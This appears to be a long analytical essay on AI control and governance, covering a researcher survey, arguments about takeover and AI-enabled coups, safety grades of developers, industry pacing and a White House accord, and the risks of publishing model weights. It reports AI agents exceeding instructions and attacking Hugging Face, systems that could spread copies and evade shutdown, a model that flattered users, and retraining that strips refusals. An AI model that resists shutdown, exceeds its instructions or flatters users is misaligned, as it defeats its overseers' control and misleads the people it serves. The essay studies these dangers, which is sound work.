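| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
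| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" view. These clusters are correlations between answers, not separate groups of respondents, and many people may hold some beliefs from each.

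Industry respondents leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no drives of their own (3.50) and that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation (3.36). Academics leaned slightly the same way on both statements. These averages suggest that some respondents hold both views, although each group could instead be split into opposing camps. Respondents who agreed with both statements may have had different systems in mind for each, since someone can consistently expect most future AIs to be tools and a few very advanced ones to be agents.

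Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about subgoals. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about two dozen people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

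The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be partly true, but worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it. Respondents also read a short passage about AI, in most cases one warning of its dangers, and their opinions hardly changed when they rated the statements again. A single passage is a weak test of what a real education in the subject would do, but the result does not support the idea that information alone would close the gap. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods than the others did.

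Field's recruitment limits how far the results apply to AI researchers as a whole. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Field published the results in February 2025, before the 2026 incidents, and warns that expert opinion on AI can change quickly.

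A larger and more representative survey would still not show who is right. Expert opinion is useful evidence when the experts have tested the question or seen reliable results, but most of these respondents barely knew one of the main arguments. Their views also correlated with what they wanted to happen. Those who wanted people to build AGI soon tended to agree that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off (an average of 3.4), while those who wanted nobody ever to build it disagreed (1.8). Their beliefs about the off switch may have shaped these preferences, or the reverse.

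## Whether it matters who develops the system

Field asked researchers whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, but not which people. Public debate is often about who will have control, particularly whether a responsible company or a democratic country will build the most powerful systems first. An owner cannot put good intentions into practice with a system that nobody can control, but if somebody can control it, the owner's intentions may decide what happens to everyone else.

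### A power that nobody holds

A tool adds to its owner's power. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that this will be less true of AI as it becomes more intelligent, general and, above all, autonomous. He expects a superintelligence to absorb power from its owners instead, and gives three reasons.

One is that people would be trying to restrict something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves, and he expects them to lose that contest no matter what restrictions they start with.

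Another argument is that control would fail even if the system were perfectly aligned. Aguirre compares the system's owner to a chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs 50 times faster than she does. If she spends a five-day week considering a proposal, her staff get through 250 working days, or about a year. Even loyal staff would have to settle most matters without her, and she could read only a tiny part of what they produced.

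Finally, Aguirre argues that the conditions in which companies develop AI undermine controls that might otherwise work. Competition pushes companies to hurry, customers save money by delegating more to AI, and a system might spread copies of itself beyond anyone's reach.

He concludes that the first developer of a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all, and that being first would only determine who released an uncontrollable power into the world. A race to build one would therefore defeat its own purpose, he argues. In *Keep the Future Human* he adds that each competitor believes it is the best one to hold a power that no institution could control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the later essay gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

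The argument about a contest assumes that the system's aims conflict with people's. A system like LawZero's Predictor, if it worked as intended, would not resist control. The comparison with the slow executive also assumes that the company keeps working while she thinks. An owner could order the system to wait for each important decision and accept the loss of speed, though this helps only if the system obeys. Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems whose abilities people expand gradually and with extreme care, but he thinks this would need an almost complete reversal of current priorities. If one developer made that reversal and the others did not, it would matter a good deal which of them built superintelligence first.

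Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI by training rather than designing it piece by piece, and so cannot choose precisely what it will want. They expect that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would want something other than human welfare, could outmatch humanity, and would kill everyone in the course of getting what it wanted. This argument doesn't depend on the developer's motives, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, with no exemption for careful companies.

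The book's conclusion about developers holds only if every one of them is almost certain to fail. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that they could fail. The CoinRun networks learned a goal their trainers hadn't intended, but their trainers could prevent this once they knew what to look for. Grace's point that learned values might differ only slightly from intended ones is also still a serious reply, at least for systems that aren't deceiving their developers.

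### When the owner makes a difference

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when the identity of the owner matters. Suppose that losing control is worth 0, and that keeping control is worth 1 if the owner is good and 0.4 if the owner is worse. Then:

expected value = chance of keeping control × value of the owner's aims

| Good owner's chance of control | Worse owner's chance of control | Expected value, good owner | Expected value, worse owner | Gap |
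|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

If both owners have a 10% chance of controlling the system, replacing the worse owner with the good one gains 0.06, while raising the worse owner's chance to 90% would gain 0.32. So who owns the system matters less than improving the chance of control when control is unlikely, and about equally unlikely for everyone. If both owners have a 90% chance, replacing the worse one gains 0.54, while raising the worse owner's chance to 100% gains 0.04.

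In the last row, either owner would probably lose control, but it still matters which one develops the system. Most of the gap between them comes from competence, and it would still be 0.20 if their aims were equally good. This is the best argument for caring which company leads, because the company's leaders don't have to be unusually virtuous, only more cautious, more willing to stop, or better at security. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights also becomes an owner, and the original developer's caution then makes little difference.

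The calculation also assumes that any owner is better than none. Someone who considers a permanent tyranny worse than losing control could give the owner's aims a negative value. If that value is −0.5, raising the chance of control from 10% to 90% lowers the expected value from −0.05 to −0.45.

### What a successful owner might do

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. An AI able to do those people's work would remove that check. The paper describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could openly deploy systems loyal to him alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could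 keep the most powerful capabilities, such as those for planning and hacking, to itself.

Each method of seizing power needs an AI system that obeys, so learning to make systems obey increases the danger. The person seizing power could also lead an AI company or an elected government. A developer being based in a democracy is therefore reassuring only if courts, staff or a legislature can stop the people in charge.

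Many people still argue that democratic countries should lead. In late 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in advanced AI. Anthropic has described a future in which American policymakers fail to keep computing power from Chinese companies, those companies catch up or pull ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression on a huge scale. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei took a similar position in a June 2026 essay, presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls against autocracies.

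*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* replies that a government's repression of its own citizens doesn't make it a threat to other countries. This is a fair point about foreign policy, and it weakens the case for treating a Chinese lead in AI as an attack on Americans. But the repression still harms those citizens, so anyone who cares about their welfare has a reason to prefer that someone else own the system.

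Developers' aims can also change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course and sought defence partners. Governments can override developers too. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners in June 2026 and lifted the ban about two weeks later. A judgement about who should build a system therefore has to consider who may later control it.

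Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Zelikow's co-authors, later helped write a strategy that takes rivals' fears more seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will feel threatened by a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate or disarm everyone else. They therefore expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

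In the calculation above, each state would give its own control a value near 1 and its rival's a value near 0. The rule "let the better owner lead" can't settle which state should lead, because both will claim to be the better owner. Deterrence can work without agreement on that, but each state needs to see how close the other is to a superintelligence, which may be hard to judge from outside a data centre. A mistaken strike could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

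### How developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organisation, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices, twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that they used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some results, with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison:

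| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D, 6th place | 4th place |
| xAI | D, 4th place | F, 7th place |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not assessed | F, last place |

Scores differ much more between companies than the top companies' scores have changed. For example, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so a developer's country doesn't predict its grade well. Mistral, the French company, came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

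The grades cover a company's practices and what it publishes about them, and eWeek cautions that they don't certify how safely its models behave. The experiments described earlier don't reliably rank developers by how often their models misbehave either. Secrecy also affects the grades. The three failing companies and Alibaba did not answer the Institute's survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models for others to download and modify. A company that discloses little may be doing more than outsiders can see, but its silence makes that harder to check.

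The index somewhat supports the view that developers differ in caution, but nobody has worked out how a grade translates into a chance of keeping control. If a C+ means a 30% chance and an F means 10%, the choice of developer matters a great deal, but if the chances are 11% and 10%, it matters very little. The reviewers judged every company's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", which fits the smaller difference better, although this is an opinion about preparations and not a measured failure rate.

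Willingness to stop is harder to grade, because a company's promise to stop isn't tested until the company has to keep it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified levels of danger. Three of the four have the best overall grades. Yet according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI later paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. Neither the accusations nor OpenAI's pause is enough to predict what a company would do if stopping meant permanently losing its lead.

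### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic was founded partly on the idea that a careful developer could compete at the front of the industry and push its rivals towards safer practices. Earlier in 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also written in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped.

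Amodei changed his position on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

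He also warned against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. The admission is significant because he heads the company with the highest safety grade. If the tendency to exceed instructions comes from methods all the companies use, choosing the most careful company reduces the danger but does not remove it.

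His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the second step could require a model that showed a specified ability, such as breaking into software at a certain success rate, to pass specified alignment tests before the company developed it further.

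Amodei still cares who leads. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation of all leading US companies the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

The earlier calculation helps to explain how a company could have good reasons both to join a race and to want it to slow down. Suppose the good owner has a 30% chance of control if it works without a rival, and the worse owner 10%. If the good one stays out, the worse one builds the system, with an expected value of 0.04. If the good one joins in, suppose that haste halves both chances, to 15% and 5%, and that each is equally likely to finish first:

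½ × 0.15 × 1 + ½ × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.085

Joining is better than staying out, even though the race has made both developers less safe. But if both slowed down enough for a 30% chance of control, the expected value would be 0.21, more than twice what joining the race gives. If the race were bad enough to cut both original chances to a fifth, joining would give 0.034, and the good owner would do better to stay out. The argument that a careful company should compete therefore depends on how much its entry makes everyone hurry.

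### Support and suspicion

Other developers quickly supported Amodei, at least in words. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditing, but said that a handful of entities must not control the most advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

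Critics asked why Amodei should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would protect established companies from new competitors, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These objections show why a company's own account of its caution isn't enough, though they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. An evaluator that depends on the company for so much money may not entirely solve the problem.

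The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes would extend beyond the borders of a democratic alliance. It proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

American competition law is a more immediate problem. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If restricting output were its only purpose, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. An agreement to share safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly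 agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

Amodei thinks the government would have to grant a waiver for some kinds of coordination, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former competition officials who doubt that companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". But existing guidance on sharing information about cyber threats doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, which is the part of the plan that a careful developer can't carry out alone.

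### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it asks companies to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and assigns no government agency to supervise it.

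None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the commitments don't go much further than those the leading companies had already made. It says another clause, under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, could matter more. If that clause works as the waiver Amodei wanted, the companies could begin to coordinate. But the accord also makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, so for now the accord's success depends largely on the companies' caution.

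It also leaves out many developers. Of the nine companies in the summer safety index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai did not sign. All four publish models for others to download, so any agreement that relies on a few companies keeping control of their own systems would not cover many of the models people can run.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

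David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He also said that companies now measure the time between generations of models in weeks. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls 13 weeks after the signing, so a company may have time to train and release another generation before any auditor starts work.

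## Whether it matters that the weights are published

Auditors and governments can put pressure on a company that runs its own models. They have much less leverage once the company publishes the weights, because other people can then run the model too. Supporters of open release think the benefits outweigh this loss. Others think publishing the weights hardly matters, because nobody can reliably control the most advanced systems anyway.

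### What release changes

A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can record and filter this text, ban a customer, and change or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and put it in a scaffold, without the developer knowing.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would still work even if websites stopped offering the file.

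A developer's intention to make a tool therefore does not constrain what other people do with it. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions and publishes it with software that asks for approval before running any command. Someone else can remove the approval step, which gives them Tallinn's "master" program. Another person can train the model further with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Even LawZero's theorem would no longer cover a published Predictor retrained in this way.

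AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a harmless case of outsiders running open models as agents. In tests published in July 2026, AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a simulated company network to attack on their own. AISI, not the developers, chose the goal and the limits. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

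Customers of closed models also build agents, so the developer's intention doesn't determine how people use a closed model. But the developer can notice an unwelcome use and cut it off.

In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who had studied the subject at OpenAI, argued that agents blur the line between misuse and misalignment. Misusing an agent largely means telling it to pursue a harmful aim by itself. After that, its behaviour may look the same as if it had chosen the aim on its own. If he is right, anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider misalignment as well as misuse.

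### The argument that release is secondary

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander argues that releasing weights openly adds little to the danger of AI taking over. Nobody knows how to align AI, he writes, so the big companies have no control over it that hobbyists could undermine. If the companies did learn to align it, their best closed models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones, and could use that time to warn people and help them prepare. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that.

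Alexander seems right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, but a company can sometimes stop a model it hasn't aligned. OpenAI shut down all work with the main model's family within days of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If thousands of people had been running copies of that model, OpenAI could not have stopped them. So closed developers have some control that they would lose by publishing their weights, although it may not extend to a system that can evade shutdown. The attack also partly supports Alexander, because keeping the main model's weights private did not prevent it.

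His figure of six months is easier to check. Researchers find the earliest closed model that performs as well as a new open one, then count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI has done this with an index of overall capability, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results on cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2 separately.

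| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
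| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Six months is within the range of these results, but Epoch's four months for overall capability is a third shorter. Alexander also says the lead has stayed the same for several years, whereas AISI found it had narrowed on cyber tasks. Epoch's October figure is higher again, possibly because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 or because Epoch uses a different test.

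People would also have less warning than the lag suggests, because they first have to notice the danger. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the first agent's attempt to get online through the package service and the investigation that connected the company to the attack. A similar delay would use up more than half of a four-month lag. The comparison is rough because the lag is counted from a model's release, and the main model at OpenAI was unreleased.

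When an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who waited five months for the open model could make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

Alexander finds misuse more troubling than takeover. He accepts that nobody can permanently align an open model, since anyone can retrain it. But he expects misuse to start small. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that governments will panic and ban open models after the first deaths. He would therefore save political effort for the risk of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might come without warning. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there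 may be no attack before AI reaches the more dangerous level.

Another problem with relying on a late ban is that it wouldn't recall the copies people already had. This matters little if those copies are only slightly dangerous and the ban stops the release of worse ones, but it matters a great deal if a published model can already do much more than anyone has tried. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those advertised. Alexander says that people today can use an open model but not improve on it, which is roughly true only of training a new leading model.

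### Flaws that people discover late

Releasing the weights also makes misalignment much harder to correct if it is discovered late. Suppose 100,000 organisations run the same model, and researchers find after a year that it sabotages certain kinds of work. A closed developer could withdraw the model from every customer within a day, but an open developer could only publish a warning and a corrected version. If 95% of the organisations switched promptly, 5,000 would still be running the flawed model.

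Some of them might not know they had it. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed several times, in different countries. Researchers are developing ways to work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but they can't check an unpublished model this way.

The same lack of oversight helps people who cause harm deliberately. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

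With so many operators, safety depends on the least careful ones. If 10,000 people run a model as an agent and one in a thousand removes every limit, there will be ten unrestricted agents. Ten agents with today's abilities might do only limited damage, but even one could be too many if it could spread and resist shutdown.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Filters and monitoring are software outside the model, so whoever runs an open model can leave them out. Developers can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and further training can make it available again.

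Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models in *TamperBench*, some with extra defences designed to survive retraining. They applied nine kinds of modification and excluded results where the model lost much of its general ability. At least one modification made each model far more willing to answer harmful requests, including those with extra defences. The models were fairly small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and the test measured willingness to answer rather than actual harm. Retraining a model for a legitimate purpose can also accidentally weaken its refusals.

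Some developers build few refusals into their models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. CAISI found that the model blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models. CAISI added that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, even if those safeguards hold up well against cleverly worded requests.

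Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. A model that has only learned to refuse needs much less retraining because it already has the knowledge.

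O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how far this result extends. Their models had only 6.9 billion weights and were weak for their size, and 10,000 steps is not many for a determined group. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with that, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied information.

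Filtering seems to remove knowledge but not tendencies, which is its most important limitation for the debate about tools and agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general behaviour such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Pursuing a goal through many steps is also general behaviour. So filtering might stop a published model from explaining how to make a weapon, but it probably wouldn't stop someone from turning the model into an agent.

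*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a network that the developer can switch off. A developer could perhaps publish the model without those parts. The method is at an early stage, and it too concerns what a model knows.

### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026 a large group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised the letter to counter any move by the US government to restrict open models. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

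The letter concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. With open models, many independent researchers can look for faults, customers don't depend on one supplier, and defenders can use models comparable to their attackers'.

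Good evidence supports the first of these benefits. If the weights of the main model in the Hugging Face attack had been published, METR's investigators could have run experiments on it instead of relying on OpenAI's transcripts, and other researchers could have repeated the experiments. Casper and colleagues say the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. They add that researchers need openness about methods and evaluations, which publishing weights does not guarantee.

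Publishing the weights also spreads power. A company that can withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on it, and a government can use that power through the company, as when the United States kept Anthropic's Mythos from foreigners. Nobody can withdraw a model that people run themselves. Publication would also make it harder for a small group to keep the most powerful capabilities to itself, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. It wouldn't remove the danger, since the group could still have newer models and far more computing power.

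In a separate statement in late July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful model, and he thought publishing the weights had no bearing on that danger. He also thought it would do little good to forbid American businesses to use open models, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them.

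But Amodei disputed the letter's claim that openness helps defenders. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on how quickly defenders can act. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Defenders could use the same model to find such flaws first, but users aren't protected until they install the repairs. But Ngo argues that governments that build biological weapons will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so publication may do more for the people defending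 against them.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open ones. These interests are a reason to prefer Amodei's tests to either side's assurances. The tests would also need to include retraining the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

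### Control of closed and open models

Aguirre's five conditions for control help to separate the problems that release creates from those that exist anyway.

| Condition | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | The developer can study the weights and records of use, but understands only part of what the weights compute | Anyone can study the weights, with the same difficulty, but nobody has records of most uses |
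| Goal modification | The developer can retrain the model for all customers, without being sure what it will then pursue | Anyone can retrain their own copy, with the same uncertainty, but nobody can retrain every copy |
| Behavioural boundaries | The developer can filter, monitor and ban, though imperfectly | Each operator decides which limits to keep |
| Decision override | The user can reverse some actions, and the developer can block others | Only the operator can step in |
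| Emergency shutdown | The developer can stop every copy on its own computers, if the system doesn't evade it | Each operator can stop one copy, on the same condition, and nobody can stop them all |

Publishing the weights matters most for boundaries and shutdown, because no one can then impose them on every copy from one place. It may make the model more comprehensible, since more people can examine it. Whether or not the weights are published, nobody has solved the problems of understanding what a network computes, giving it a chosen goal and stopping a system that resists.

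The systems that companies run today generally stop when somebody shuts them down, so it matters whether one company can shut down every copy. If a system could evade every attempt to stop it, its developer would gain little from keeping the weights private, and Alexander's argument would largely hold.

A developer cannot take back its weights once it has published them. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing a model in stages, first to a small group and then more widely, so that the developer can look for problems while it can still withdraw the model.
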